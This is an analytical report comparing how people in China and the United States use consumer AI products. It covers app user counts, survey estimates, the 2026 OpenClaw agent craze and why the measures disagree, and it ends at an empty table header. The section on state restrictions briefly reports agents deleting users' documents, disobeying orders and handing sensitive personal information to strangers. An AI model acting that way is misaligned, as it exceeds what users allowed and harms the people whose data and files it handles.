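# Consumer AI use in China and the United States: the gap, its explanations and who profits

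## Consumer AI products in China and the United States

People in China and the United States use artificial intelligence for much the same personal tasks, such as looking up facts, drafting messages, planning trips and asking about their health, but they use almost entirely different products. By some measures, the share of people who use AI is about twice as high in the United States as in China, although executives and analysts say that China leads in everyday AI.

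The consumer deployment gap is the difference in how widely people in China and the United States use AI in private life. Which country leads depends on the measure, and much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of AI use.

### The vocabulary

Generative AI is software trained on enormous collections of examples to produce new text, pictures, sound, video or program code on request. Google's Gemini, for example, can write an essay and draw a picture. Most people encounter generative AI through a chatbot, a program that answers typed or spoken questions in ordinary language. The best-known chatbot is ChatGPT, from the San Francisco company OpenAI.

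An AI-native app is one whose main purpose is AI. The largest in China is Doubao, an assistant from ByteDance, the company behind the video apps Douyin and TikTok. Embedded AI means AI features inside an app that people already use for something else, such as Xiaowei, an assistant that the internet company Tencent is testing inside its messaging app WeChat. Counts of AI users that include embedded AI can include people who did not choose to use it, such as someone who gets an AI answer when searching in a shopping app.

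QuestMobile, a Chinese research firm that measures app use, reports separate monthly totals for three kinds of AI product. In September 2026, 546 million people used AI-native apps, 639 million used AI features inside other apps, and 783 million used the AI that phone makers put on their handsets (杨, 2026, *QuestMobile发布Q3中国AI应用市场发展报告*). Those add up to far more than the 1.28 billion people who used the mobile internet in China in June (杨, 2026, *QuestMobile2026 中国移动互联网半年报告*), which means many people must be in more than one group.

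WeChat is a super app, which combines messaging, payment, shopping and other services. Chan (2026), in *Americans are busy getting angry and throwing a fit about AI*, describes it as primarily a messaging tool that people also use to order food and pay for things. An assistant inside such an app is available where users already keep their contacts, make payments and order food.

An AI agent breaks a complex task into workable steps and then completes them, according to The Wire China. For example, it can book a table at a restaurant, while a chatbot can only suggest where to eat. OpenClaw, which the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger created in 2025, is the agent that became popular in China. A college student in Macao whom Chan interviewed used it to generate promotional videos and manage social media accounts during an internship at an estate agency.

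The last term is "open-weight model". A model is the trained system behind an app. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, the numbers set during training, so that anyone can download the model and run it. The Chinese company DeepSeek does this, while OpenAI keeps the models behind ChatGPT on its own servers. Other companies can run DeepSeek's model inside their own apps, as Tencent has done, so a count of the DeepSeek app's users leaves out some of the people who use the model.

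### The products and their users

Three of the four main Chinese owners of consumer AI assistants were internet giants before they had an AI product. ByteDance has Doubao. Alibaba, which owns the shopping platform Taobao, has Qwen, which is both an app and a family of models. Tencent has Yuanbao, a separate app, and Xiaowei, an assistant inside WeChat. The fourth, DeepSeek, is a young company from Hangzhou with an app of the same name. Smaller rivals include Kimi, from the start-up Moonshot, and Wenxin, from the search company Baidu.

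In the United States, OpenAI makes ChatGPT and Google makes Gemini. Meta offers Meta AI, largely inside Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Microsoft uses the name Copilot for several assistants, some of them for work, in Windows, Office and elsewhere. Anthropic makes Claude and has tended to report its revenue and business customers rather than its number of users.

The table below combines QuestMobile's estimates for the Chinese apps, which cover use only within China, with companies' counts of their own users, which are the source for the American apps and Tencent's Xiaowei. Tencent gave its figure with its third-quarter results in November 2026, which *小微日活3000万* (卫夕指北, 2026) goes through point by point. OpenAI's figure is from its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026), and Gemini's is from PPC Land's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says* (October 2026). Meta's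 chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, gave the Meta AI figure to shareholders in May 2025, and Microsoft gave the Copilot figure on an earnings call in October 2025. These last two figures are old enough that they show little more than rough size.

| Product | Owner | Active users | Who counted | Where |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao | ByteDance | 419 million monthly, 181 million daily (September 2026) | QuestMobile | China |
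| Qwen | Alibaba | 158 million monthly, 29 million daily (September 2026) | QuestMobile | China |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | 123 million monthly (September 2026) | QuestMobile | China |
| Yuanbao | Tencent | Under 130 million monthly (first half of 2026) | Inferred from QuestMobile's ranking | China |
| Xiaowei | Tencent | 30 million daily (November 2026) | Tencent | WeChat users in the test |
| ChatGPT | OpenAI | 1.2 billion weekly (September 2026) | OpenAI | Worldwide |
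| Gemini | Google | Over 1 billion monthly (October 2026) | Alphabet, Google's parent | Worldwide |
| Meta AI | Meta | About 1 billion monthly (May 2025) | Meta | Worldwide |
| Copilot family | Microsoft | Over 150 million monthly (October 2025) | Microsoft | Worldwide, work versions included |

The figures for American products include users worldwide. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic do not offer their assistants in mainland China, mostly for regulatory reasons, so nearly all of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users live elsewhere. Doubao's 419 million users are all in China and are counted monthly, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Americans make little use of Chinese assistants, but they can download DeepSeek's app, and a great many did in early 2025. QuestMobile's count excludes them.

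User figures for the same app can differ. QuestMobile put WeChat at 1.154 billion monthly users in China in its ranking for the first half of 2026, published in 凤凰网科技's *QuestMobile发布AI原生APP用户规模榜* (2026). Tencent reports 1.45 billion, but it counts accounts and combines the Chinese and international versions of the app.

Yuanbao's entry in the table is based on the same ranking, which lists Doubao, Qwen and DeepSeek as the top three AI-native apps. DeepSeek is at 130 million, so Yuanbao must have had fewer.

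### How lopsided the Chinese market is

In December 2025 the technology writer Afra Wang, speaking about AI agents, told The Wire China that American markets consolidate toward two or three winners, while China has seven or eight serious players and the number keeps growing. Among China's general assistants, by contrast, Doubao a year later has more monthly users than Qwen and DeepSeek combined, and its lead is widening. TechNode's *QuestMobile* (2026) gives midyear figures of 382 million for Doubao, 167 million for Qwen and 130 million for DeepSeek. By September Doubao had gained 37 million users, and the other two had each lost a few million.

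Monthly user counts overstate regular use, because one visit in a month is enough to count. In September, about 43% of Doubao's monthly users opened it on a given day, compared with about 18% of Qwen's. According to QuestMobile data reported in 金融界's *豆包、DeepSeek分居月人均使用频次和时长首位，QuestMobile报告称AI入口大战接近尾声* (2026), the average Doubao user opened the app 72 times that month and the average DeepSeek user about 66 times. The average was 39 for Yuanbao, 26 for Kimi and fewer than 20 for Qwen. DeepSeek's users also spent slightly longer in the app over the month than Doubao's, 137 minutes compared with 133. So DeepSeek, third by monthly users, has a smaller but committed audience, while a large share of Qwen's 158 million users seem to use it only occasionally.

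Doubao is not yet as much a part of Chinese life as the big apps that came before it. It had 382 million monthly users, but ranked only 16th among all Chinese apps, with a third of WeChat's audience. In *Can WeChat become China's killer AI app?* (2026), published in The Straits Times, Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke argued that no Chinese firm had created a killer AI app. Her candidate was WeChat itself, with an assistant inside.

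卫夕指北 divides the 30 million daily users of Xiaowei, WeChat's AI assistant, by WeChat's 1.449 billion monthly accounts and gets about 2%. Comparing daily users with monthly accounts understates the share. More importantly, Tencent had not opened Xiaowei to everyone. When its public relations director, Zhang Jun, released the user figure, the first for Xiaowei, he described a test that was still expanding (凤凰网科技, *腾讯张军谈Q3财报*, 2026). The 2% is therefore a poor measure of how many WeChat users want an assistant. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, also told analysts that Xiaowei is deliberately less capable than Muse, Meta's rival product. He plans to give all 1.4 billion users something adequate first and to match Muse within a year to 18 months.

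Lau said Yuanbao had not done as well as Tencent expected and that the company had cut its spending on the app heavily. According to 卫夕指北, Tencent is no longer trying to increase Yuanbao's user numbers and is concentrating on the app's capabilities, most recently AI search.

Chinese companies also sell AI agents for office work, and consumer totals can include their users. 界面's *QuestMobile：AI办公月活规模近2亿，千问办公多端月活第一* (2026) reports QuestMobile's October count of 193 million monthly users of AI office tools, including 46.7 million on Qwen's. A month earlier, QuestMobile had put Qwen's office tool at 7.9 million. A nearly sixfold increase in a month is possible after a big launch, but a change in what QuestMobile counts seems at least as likely. These users are mostly people at work, and they belong in a measure of private use only if they also use the tools outside work.

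### From ChatGPT to the agent wave

Consumer AI became a mass product after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Within a year, Chinese companies had launched chatbots for their home market, including ByteDance's Doubao in August 2023.

In January 2025 DeepSeek, then little known outside the field, surged in popularity after it released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones, and published its weights. Within days its app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. The effect lasted longer in China, because larger companies could offer the model to their own users. Tencent added it to Yuanbao in February 2025. Alibaba, which had concentrated on models and business customers, relaunched Qwen as a consumer app in November 2025.

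Agents arrived in both countries during 2025. The Wire China's examples from that year include Google's system for automated shopping payments, Microsoft's tool for managing agents in companies, Alibaba's sourcing agent Accio and the Chinese newcomer Manus. In 2026, China stood out for the rush to install OpenClaw, an agent that did not come from China.

That rush followed the Lunar New Year holiday in February, when the big Chinese companies ran costly promotions to draw people to their assistants. In March about 50 people queued outside the Beijing headquarters of Cheetah, a mobile internet company, for engineers to help them install OpenClaw on their laptops. Chan reports that similar scenes continued for days, and took place in Shenzhen too. A 41-year-old human resources manager in the crowd said she was worried about falling behind and hoped the tool would screen résumés for her. The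 authorities issued several warnings about data leaks, but these did little to reduce interest. Tencent connected OpenClaw to WeChat.

In June, Tencent agreed to let the AI assistants on Huawei, Honor, Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo phones give commands to WeChat, which it had been reluctant to open to outsiders (Chang, 2026, *WeChat to take commands from AI assistants in major shift for Tencent*). The same month, it began testing Xiaowei, a WeChat assistant for chores such as food orders and bookings, open only to selected users (ABC Color, 2026, *La app china WeChat inicia pruebas de un asistente de IA integrado*). *WeChat begins testing Xiaowei as Tencent eyes a Q3 AI rollout* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Tencent was aiming for a full public launch in the third quarter. Tencent missed that target, as the test was still running in mid-November.

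In September the average user of AI-native apps in China opened them 88.2 times a month and spent 173.5 minutes in them, down from 92.7 times and 183 minutes at midyear but still far above the year before. QuestMobile attributes the dip to a retreat from agents and calls it a natural filtering of users. Some people probably tried an agent and found no use for it. On personal computers, where the office agents run, the number of people using AI programs kept rising, though only from 18 million in June to 26 million in September.

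## The view that China is ahead

People who think China is ahead in consumer AI argue that new AI reaches ordinary users faster there, though they mostly accept that American companies have the better models. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, published the fullest version of this argument in 2026, after crowds in Chinese cities queued to install the agent OpenClaw.

### Platforms, the state and the public

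CFR's *China’s platform economy is an AI deployment engine* assumes that if anyone wins the AI race, it will be whoever can adopt the latest AI at scale. It attributes much of China's adoption to competition among platforms. An agent needs access to a person's messages, payments and shopping accounts, and Tencent and Alibaba can each offer all of these without relying on a rival. Soon after OpenClaw took off, Tencent released QClaw, a personal agent, and WorkBuddy, an office agent, both of which people can control from WeChat. Alibaba followed with MuleRun in May. Americans can also connect OpenClaw to WhatsApp or iMessage, but they have to set it up themselves.

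The state also urges every sector to adopt AI through its AI Plus programme, and city governments competed to support OpenClaw ventures with free computing credits and cash. CFR credits the authorities with reacting quickly to the risks, first with security advice and then, in May, with national guidance that describes nineteen scenarios for using agents. It also calls the Chinese public tech-literate and engaged, in contrast to a YouGov poll in which 68% of Americans said they distrust AI that acts on their behalf. CFR argues that these forces together produce deployment "at a scale and speed without parallel in the United States".

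Price also matters, because an agent can use five to thirty times as many tokens per task as a chat does (tokens are the small units of text that models process and companies bill for). Chinese models can cost between a twentieth and a fifth as much as American ones, while Anthropic, citing engineering constraints, began charging its subscribers extra to use OpenClaw.

CFR's case is about agents, and nearly all its evidence comes from one product. CFR does not claim that a larger share of Chinese people use AI, and it acknowledges that Americans are increasingly using AI tools. Some of the other evidence for a Chinese lead has little to do with consumers. Gordon (2026) reports in *'Raise a lobster'* that in early February, Chinese models among the top nine on OpenRouter overtook American ones in tokens processed. OpenRouter is a marketplace where developers anywhere can buy access to many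 companies' models, so the ranking reflects price and quality more than daily life in China.

Executives and investors made a similar case on 11 June 2026 at a summit in Shenzhen hosted by the Hong Kong stock exchange. According to *China leads US in everyday AI apps but firms are overvalued* (Shen, 2026), Chi Zhang of Alibaba Cloud said China's biggest advantage was in applications, because of its many entrepreneurs and engineers and its stage of economic development. Zhang also said that China lagged in computing power and was "100 days behind" in frontier models. Lixue Xia, chief executive of the computing provider Infinigence AI, pointed to energy, infrastructure and open-source software as sources of growth.

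Zhang and Xia both work for companies that sell computing power to businesses building AI applications, so they have a commercial interest in promoting this view. Alibaba also owns the South China Morning Post, which published Shen's report and disclosed the connection. The speakers' warning that Chinese AI firms look increasingly overvalued is harder to explain as salesmanship.

### Everyday uses

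Lizzi Lee, who studies China's economy and technology at the Asia Society Policy Institute, told Chan that competition is shifting from models to ecosystems and that Chinese users are "basically acting as real-time testers at scale". If she is right, a company with a weaker model could still improve quickly, because it sees which tasks people attempt and where the product fails. But ChatGPT, which is used worldwide, has more testers than any Chinese assistant, so a Chinese advantage would have to come from the kinds of tasks people give their assistants, such as paying for things or ordering a meal.

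Reporters have found many examples of people using AI in daily life. Chan mentions people booking travel, ordering food and hailing rides with it. Jason Tong, a 64-year-old retired IT engineer in Shanghai, asks Doubao and Kimi everyday questions, and in March he joined a blood glucose monitoring service that uses an AI model to write health advice for him. Zhao Yikang, the student in Macao who used OpenClaw during his internship, had AI build a website for the photo business he plans to start, which took ten minutes and cost less than 5 yuan (70 cents). Reuters' *OpenClaw Craze Turns Ordinary Chinese into 'Lobster' Farmers* (2026) describes Fan Xinquan, a 60-year-old retired electronics worker in Beijing who was training an OpenClaw agent to organise what he knows about his industry, hoping it would do better than a chatbot.

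These people are probably keener on AI than most. Tong and Fan both had technical careers, and Fan was speaking at an AI company's event. Some of the uses CFR lists, such as translating livestreams and automating replies to takeaway orders, also sound more like small-business use than personal use.

### OpenClaw in March 2026

Gordon describes OpenClaw as a harness, software that surrounds a model and uses it to carry out tasks. The user picks a model from any AI company, and OpenClaw supplies instructions for splitting a goal into subtasks, connections to tools such as email and calendars, and a memory of what the agent has already done. The user can then send it requests through a messaging app, for example to check their email regularly and answer certain messages. Its developer, Peter Steinberger, joined OpenAI in February 2026. Chinese users call training an agent "raising a lobster",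 after the red lobster in the logo.

Early versions of OpenClaw were hard to install. Users needed a paid access key for a model and had to type a series of commands, according to Huxiu's *龙虾之父，困在了龙虾里* (2026). Chinese companies offered to install it for them. On a Friday in March nearly 1,000 people, including students, retirees and office workers, lined up outside Tencent's headquarters in Shenzhen, where its engineers installed the software. The online retailer JD.com sold remote help for 399 yuan ($58), as CNBC reported in *Lobster buffet* (2026). Freelance engineers charged 500 yuan to install OpenClaw on site, and would also remove it for a fee. One Beijing programmer's installation business grew to more than 100 employees and 7,000 orders within weeks, according to CFR. The shopping site Tmall reported a 40% rise in computer sales that month as people bought machines for their agents.

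Vinko Zhao, who helped organise an event in Beijing, said in an interview there that many people did not really know what OpenClaw was but worried about not having it (Ruwitch, 2026, *Building AI bots becomes the latest viral craze in China*). The companies had a commercial reason to encourage them. Installation was free, but Tencent charged for the cloud servers and the calls to AI models, as the newsletter China Innovation Watch points out.

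Local governments also encouraged adoption. Shenzhen's Longgang district offered up to 10 million yuan ($1.4 million) to "one-person companies", businesses in which one or a few people do most of the work with AI. Wuxi offered up to 5 million yuan for uses of OpenClaw in robotics and industry, and a district of Suzhou proposed 30 days of free office space, accommodation and meals. This money was for businesses, so it does little to explain why a retiree would want an agent. Still, TechRadar's *Why is OpenClaw so popular in China?* concludes that institutions coordinated a meaningful part of adoption. CFR would probably agree, since it argues in part that the state can speed up adoption.

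Other parts of the state were trying to slow adoption. On 11 March the authorities restricted state-run companies and government agencies from installing OpenClaw on office devices. They told bank employees to declare any copies they already had, and the restrictions covered personal phones connected to company networks (CyberDesserts (2026), in *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not*). Several schools also banned OpenClaw. Users calling themselves "lobster victims" complained that their agents had deleted documents or disobeyed orders, and The Wire China's *How the OpenClaw Frenzy Is Testing China’s AI Commitment* (2026) describes agents that gave sensitive personal information to strangers. On 22 March a national cybersecurity centre and an industry association published safety guidelines for users and companies (Cui (2026), in *Guidelines released to curb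 OpenClaw security risks*).

Supporters of this view like to repeat a contrast drawn by Steinberger, the founder of OpenClaw. He told Bloomberg that using OpenClaw might get you fired at some American companies, while not using it might get you fired at many Chinese ones. In *Interview with the founder of OpenClaw* (Ghaffary, 2026), he also said that someone had shown him a table listing each employee's name and what that person had automated that day. He thought neither country's approach was perfect.

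His remark is the impression of the person who built the product, and the ban at state companies shows that it does not hold for all Chinese employers. It is also about work, and an employee who installs an agent because a manager checks a table every day is not a good example of consumer demand.

### Testing the main number

CFR's main figure comes from SecurityScorecard, an American cybersecurity firm, which counted 85,000 active OpenClaw instances (running copies of the software) in China and 48,900 in the United States in mid-March 2026. CFR correctly describes this as nearly double the American usage, but China has about four times as many people. At the height of the Chinese craze, the United States still had more than twice as many instances per person, with about 143 per million inhabitants compared with about 60 in China.

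The raw count is also unreliable. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* explains that the firm scans the internet for copies that outsiders can reach, to warn their owners about attackers. The scan counts copies rather than people, so one company can add dozens to the total, while a careful user who has blocked outside access is not counted. At the Shenzhen event, Tencent's engineers were setting up OpenClaw on cloud servers, which are easier for a scanner to find than a laptop at home. That could inflate China's figure relative to the American one. But Tencent Cloud alone reported more than 100,000 OpenClaw users on one of its server products, so the scan probably missed many Chinese users as well.

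Other counts differ widely. China's cybersecurity notification centre found only about 23,000 active instances in the country, out of more than 200,000 worldwide (Huanqiu's *极易成为网络攻击重点目标 “养龙虾”要警惕这五类安全风险*). Censys, another company that scans the internet, found 63,070 worldwide on 31 March, fewer than SecurityScorecard had counted in the two countries alone two weeks earlier. About half were on servers belonging to Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. CyberDesserts describes those machines as developers' projects, start-up infrastructure and other rented servers. A server's location also doesn't reliably show where its user lives.

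Even at face value, 85,000 instances is one for every 16,500 people in China. A Cheetah executive told City News Service, a Chinese news site, that 99% of the public did not have OpenClaw; at one user per instance, the share would be above 99.99%. Gordon put Doubao at 315 million users that same month, about 3,700 for every OpenClaw instance in the count. SecurityScorecard's figure can show where a new tool was spreading among enthusiasts and small businesses, but it provides almost no evidence about ordinary consumers in either country.

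### Speed and breadth

Someone who thinks China is ahead can accept the per-head calculation but argue that the lead should instead be judged by how fast AI spreads and how many kinds of people and tasks it reaches. *The West is debating AI's future with half the world absent*, an opinion article by Huang and Frederik Anseel (2026), credits China with "arguably the world's fastest AI adoption".

Some evidence supports this view. At the end of January, the United States had more visible OpenClaw instances than any other country, according to Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild*. Six weeks later, SecurityScorecard counted almost twice as many in China as in the United States. The two firms used different methods, but that is unlikely to explain all of such a large change. The number of users also matters more to a company than their share of the population. If Lee is right about testers, Tencent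 learns as much from a million users in a country of 1.4 billion as it would from a million in a smaller one. OpenClaw also attracted a broader range of people in China. The Wire China mentions retirees and housewives in the crowds, whereas Ghaffary found that in the United States it had caught on mainly with developers and early adopters.

By 1 September, however, the United States again had more OpenClaw instances than China, even before adjusting for population (Capelouto, 2026, *OpenClaw agent hype dies down in China*).

  

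Interest had fallen worldwide by then. Huxiu reports that monthly visits to OpenClaw's code page dropped from a peak of 28.8 million to under 10 million, and that weekly downloads had returned to their level before the craze. Some users had moved to rivals such as Hermes Agent, so the drop does not mean that people in China gave up on agents. The fast rise and fall fit a public that is quick to try new things. If that holds for other products, it is a real difference from the United States, but it does not show lasting use.

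Official totals are stronger evidence for the argument about speed. The China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), which publishes the country's internet statistics, reported more than 600 million generative AI users in December 2025, up 142% in a year, and more than 700 million by mid-2026. Growth was still fast in the first half of 2026, but the average monthly gain was well below that of 2025.

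There is less evidence that Chinese people use AI for a wider range of tasks than Americans do. In CNNIC's report, 76% of users said they use generative AI to get answers, 48% to process images or videos and 38% to work with text, according to Yicai Global's *China’s AI Users Top 700 Million as Adoption Rate Exceeds 50%* (2026). The most common use is therefore asking a chatbot questions, which Americans also do. Showing that the range is wider in China would require a survey that asks people in both countries about the same list of tasks.

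## The view that the United States is ahead

The case for an American lead rests on how many people use AI regularly. Savannah Billman made it in The Wire China in February 2026, while Alibaba and Tencent were paying people to try their assistants over the New Year holiday. She writes that more than 90% of China's population is online and that Chinese companies offer plenty of good AI tools made for local users. Yet China's leading products have fewer regular users than America's, and Microsoft estimates that 16.3% of people in China used generative AI in 2025. Poor quality is an unlikely explanation, since by mid-2025 developers on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and code, were downloading more models from China than from any other country. Billman concludes that the problem "has less to do with supply than demand", and that many people who could easily use Chinese AI have not yet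 made it part of their daily lives.

She admits that the counting is difficult, because adapted versions of open-weight models and AI inside existing apps both blur the totals.

### Is the shortfall in demand?

Some of Billman's premises were weak from the start. According to CNNIC's *第57次中国互联网络发展状况统计报告* (2026), 80.1% of China's population was online in December 2025. The other 279 million people were offline, and nearly half of those aged six and over said they did not know how to use a computer or the internet. These people lack access, whatever they might think of AI. Billman also compares regular users in worldwide audiences with those in mainly domestic ones. She herself describes a shortage of computing power in China, which limits supply.

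Growth has since weakened the claim about demand. The share of China's population that uses generative AI rose from 17.6% to 42.8% during 2025, by CNNIC's count, and passed 50% by mid-2026. The 353 million people who started using it in 2025 did so before the cash promotions of February 2026. TechNode (2026) reported that AI-native apps had 85% more monthly users in May than a year earlier. They gained almost 50 million more by September, long after the holiday. The promotions may have brought in some of the 2026 users, but they can't explain most of the growth.

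S&P Global surveyed online adults in China, India and South Korea for *China leads the charge in GenAI adoption in Asia-Pacific* (2026). It found few who had tried AI and stopped, and most non-users in all three countries had never tried an AI tool. This is evidence against the idea that Chinese consumers tried AI and found little use for it.

Lack of interest may be the bigger obstacle in the United States. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults in February 2026, about half did not use chatbots, and six in ten non-users gave lack of interest as a major reason (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). Only 5% of non-users thought they were highly likely to use one within a year.

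The closest thing to a direct comparison also favours China. S&P Global found that 89% of Chinese online adults had used AI tools in the past year. Its *Adoption of generative AI tools is skyrocketing in the US* (2025) reports a figure of 46% from a September 2025 survey of 2,500 American internet users. The American survey is older, and use in the United States was rising by about 13 points a year, which would narrow the gap but not close it.

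The Chinese sample, though, was probably more enthusiastic about AI than Chinese internet users in general. CNNIC's 700 million users are about 62% of China's internet users, far below the sample's 89%. The two surveys may also have worded their questions differently. These surveys are reason to doubt that Americans are far ahead, but they are too unreliable to show that China leads.

### How often and for how long

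Someone who thinks the United States is ahead can accept all this growth and still argue that Americans use AI more regularly. Comparable evidence is scarce. DataReportal's *Digital 2026*, published in October 2025, found no comprehensive research comparing AI use consistently across countries, and called data for China "elusive". The alternative is to compare separate national figures.

Pew Research Center's *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily* (2026) reports that 24% of American adults in a February survey used chatbots daily, including 4% who used them almost constantly. Another 25% used them less often, so about half of American chatbot users used them daily. Tinuiti, a marketing firm, got a higher figure, 34% of adults, from a smaller survey of 1,037 people.

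The Chinese figures come from app data. QuestMobile counted 181 million daily users of Doubao in September, about 13% of China's population. If DeepSeek's users are as regular as Doubao's and nobody uses more than one app, Doubao, Qwen and DeepSeek together reach about 19%. That is below Pew's 24%, which is seven months older. But the Chinese share is of the whole population, including children, and it leaves out smaller apps and assistants inside other apps. The United States probably has the larger share of daily chatbot users, but by much less than the twofold gap some measures show.

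These figures don't separate private use from work, but *What the Data Really Say About Americans' AI Use* (Yan, 2025) does. It reports a survey by the research organisation NORC, which found that in July 2025, 14% of Americans used AI daily for personal activities and 51% never used it for them. The daily figure is probably higher now. No similar split exists for Doubao, which people also use for work.

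The American lead in time spent is less certain. ChatGPT's users spend about 215 minutes a month with it, according to *State of AI 2026* (Huang, 2026), which summarizes data from the app-analytics firm Sensor Tower. QuestMobile's figures for September are 133 minutes for Doubao and 137 for DeepSeek. But Claude's users average 120 minutes and Gemini's 100, so only ChatGPT among these three American products exceeds the Chinese apps. Huang's figures are also not limited to users in the United States, and Sensor Tower and QuestMobile may measure time differently.

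Time spent in an app is a poor measure of its usefulness. Doubao's users average less than two minutes per session, which suggests that they ask quick questions, and a good answer to a quick question should not take long.

Comparing AI with other online activity in China gives a better argument for weak demand. CNNIC reports that time spent in AI content apps grew by 177% in the year to December 2025, faster than in any other category. The increase was 510 million hours a month, which implies a total of about 800 million. People spent roughly 76 billion hours in short-video apps in December, nearly a hundred times as much.

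Some Americans also use AI only on and off. Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) tracks mobile apps in the United States and groups users by how often they open an AI app. Between December 2025 and April 2026, the most frequent group grew from 6.8% to 8.5% of its user base, and about 68% of them stayed in that group from one month to the next. Half of the least frequent users stopped each month, although about a quarter of those who had stopped came back. A survey that asks whether someone uses AI can therefore miss much of this stopping and restarting.

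The number of different tasks people use AI for shows a similar divide. The American research firm PYMNTS asks about 54 personal tasks in nine categories (PYMNTS, 2026). *Beyond the Try* (2026), its survey of 2,439 adults that ended in early January, found that the heaviest users had gone from 25 tasks to 27 in three months, while everyone else's use was flat. Chinese surveys list only a few broad purposes, so they can't show whether the typical Chinese user does more or fewer things with AI than the typical American.

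### What people use AI for

Americans and Chinese users seem to use AI for much the same broad purposes. Brookings' *How are Americans using AI?* reports a survey of 1,163 adults from the last week of June 2025, drawn from the same NORC panel as Yan's figures. It found that 57% used generative AI for at least one personal purpose, and 74% of those people used it for internet searches or browsing. According to CNNIC, 76% of Chinese users ask AI to answer questions.

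CNNIC's 2026 survey also covers images, text and office documents (央视新闻's *我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破7亿人！* (2026)). Pew's figures for each purpose (some of which appear in eMarketer's *ChatGPT leads as 49% of Americans adopt AI, changing search habits*) are shares of all adults, while CNNIC's are shares of AI users. Dividing Pew's figures by the 49% of adults who use chatbots, as in the last column below, makes them roughly comparable to CNNIC's.

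| Purpose | China: CNNIC, via 央视新闻, share of AI users | China: S&P Global, share of AI users | US: Pew, via eMarketer, share of adults | US: Pew, recalculated as share of chatbot users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and information | 76% | 49% | 42% | About 86% |
| Images or video | 48% | 31% | 24% | About 49% |
| Text | 38% | 48% (emails, CVs and reports) | No figure | No figure |
| Work summaries, minutes or slides | 33% | No figure | No figure | No figure |

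The two Chinese surveys differ more from each other than CNNIC's does from Pew's. They are 27 points apart in the first row, although S&P Global's category covered both researching topics and answering general questions. S&P Global surveyed only adults, which may account for some of the difference. Differences of ten points between the countries therefore mean very little. Looking things up is the most common use in both countries, and these figures show no sign that Chinese users have moved further beyond it.

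Companionship may be an exception. About a quarter of Chinese AI users in S&P Global's survey used AI for companionship. In Pew's survey, one in ten US adults, or about a fifth of chatbot users, used chatbots for emotional support, and fewer used them for companionship. The difference could come from the wording of the questions, since emotional support and companionship overlap and people may not admit to either.

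### Handing over whole tasks

People who think China is ahead put most weight on tasks that AI carries out rather than advises on, such as ordering a meal. Americans are wary of letting AI act for them. BetaNews' *Over a third of US adults now use AI every day* reports a Tinuiti survey in which 48% trusted AI to recommend products but only 20% trusted it to make purchases.

OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) classifies messages that people around the world send from their own ChatGPT accounts. The data does not cover mainland China. Outside work, asking for information or clarification is still the largest category. At work, people are more than twice as likely to have ChatGPT complete a task or create something. "Doing" includes editing text and writing code, which are very different from letting software spend money.

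People in China have handed purchases to an AI assistant in large numbers at least once. During the New Year promotions, so many ordered bubble tea through Alibaba's Qwen that shops and delivery drivers struggled to keep up, The Wire China reported. The episode shows that people will let an assistant buy a cheap drink when the company subsidises it, but not how many kept doing so at full price. QuestMobile linked the fall in app use over the summer to a retreat from agents. Without a Chinese survey on trust in agents or regular use of them, the American reluctance doesn't show which country is ahead.

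### AI that people do not notice

The usual objection to the case for an American lead is that it misses AI inside other apps, where much Chinese use takes place. This objection has some merit. Microsoft's estimate leaves out AI features built into other software, and Doubao is not among the 19 tools it tracks, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026).

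People may also use such features without calling them AI. QuestMobile counted 783 million users of phone makers' AI in September, more than CNNIC's total for all generative AI a few months earlier. CNNIC's figure is self-reported, and someone who asks a phone's assistant for the weather might well say they don't use generative AI.

S&P Global's survey gives a rough idea of how many Chinese AI users a count of standalone users would miss. In China, 38% of AI users used both standalone and embedded tools, compared with 21% in South Korea and 18% in India, so embedded AI seems more common in China than in those two countries. But a count of standalone users already includes people who use both, and misses only those who use embedded AI alone. More than half of the Chinese users said they went directly to AI tools. If respondents could choose only one answer, that leaves fewer than 12% who used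 embedded AI alone.

Counting embedded AI would raise the American figures too. In Pew's survey, 60% of adults read the AI summaries above search results, according to Gottfried and colleagues, which is more than use a chatbot. QuestMobile counts 639 million people in China who use AI inside other apps, about half of the country's mobile internet users. Americans also often use AI without noticing it. Brookings cites a study from late 2024 by the pollster Gallup and Telescope, in which about 99% of Americans used a product with AI features every week but only 36% realised that it contained AI. Many of those products, such as navigation apps, are not generative AI.

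Wording affects American results in the same way. In a YouGov survey, 37% of Americans used AI at least weekly for personal or leisure activities. YouGov warns that people may have counted only deliberate use, while other questions might also capture uses such as seeing an AI reply in Google's search results. In SSRS's *AI Usage in America* (2026), 65% of adults had used an AI platform in the past week for private or business purposes. Including business use explains some of the 28-point gap, but since surveys of one country can differ this much, a similar gap between two countries is not strong evidence that their usage differs.

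## How many people use AI in each country, and why the counts disagree

Published estimates of the share of people who use AI run from 16% to 89% for China and from 28% to 65% for the United States. The estimates cover different groups of people, different periods and different kinds of use.

The official Chinese figures come from CNNIC. Newsgd's *China's generative AI users double to 515 mln*, Xinhua's *China's internet user base hits 1.125 billion as AI adoption surges* (2026) and Yicai Global each report one edition of them. Microsoft covered both countries in *Global AI Adoption in 2025*. It updated the American figure in *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) and again in a September release, which IT之家 summarised in *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

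Another American figure, 54.6%, seems to come from the Real-Time Population Survey, which the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming run among people aged 18 to 64. eMarketer's headline figure of 49% comes from Pew's survey, so it isn't separate evidence. The QuestMobile percentages below are its September counts divided by the 1.28 billion mobile internet users it reported for June.

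| Country | Source | Date | Share of whom | What counts as use | Method | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
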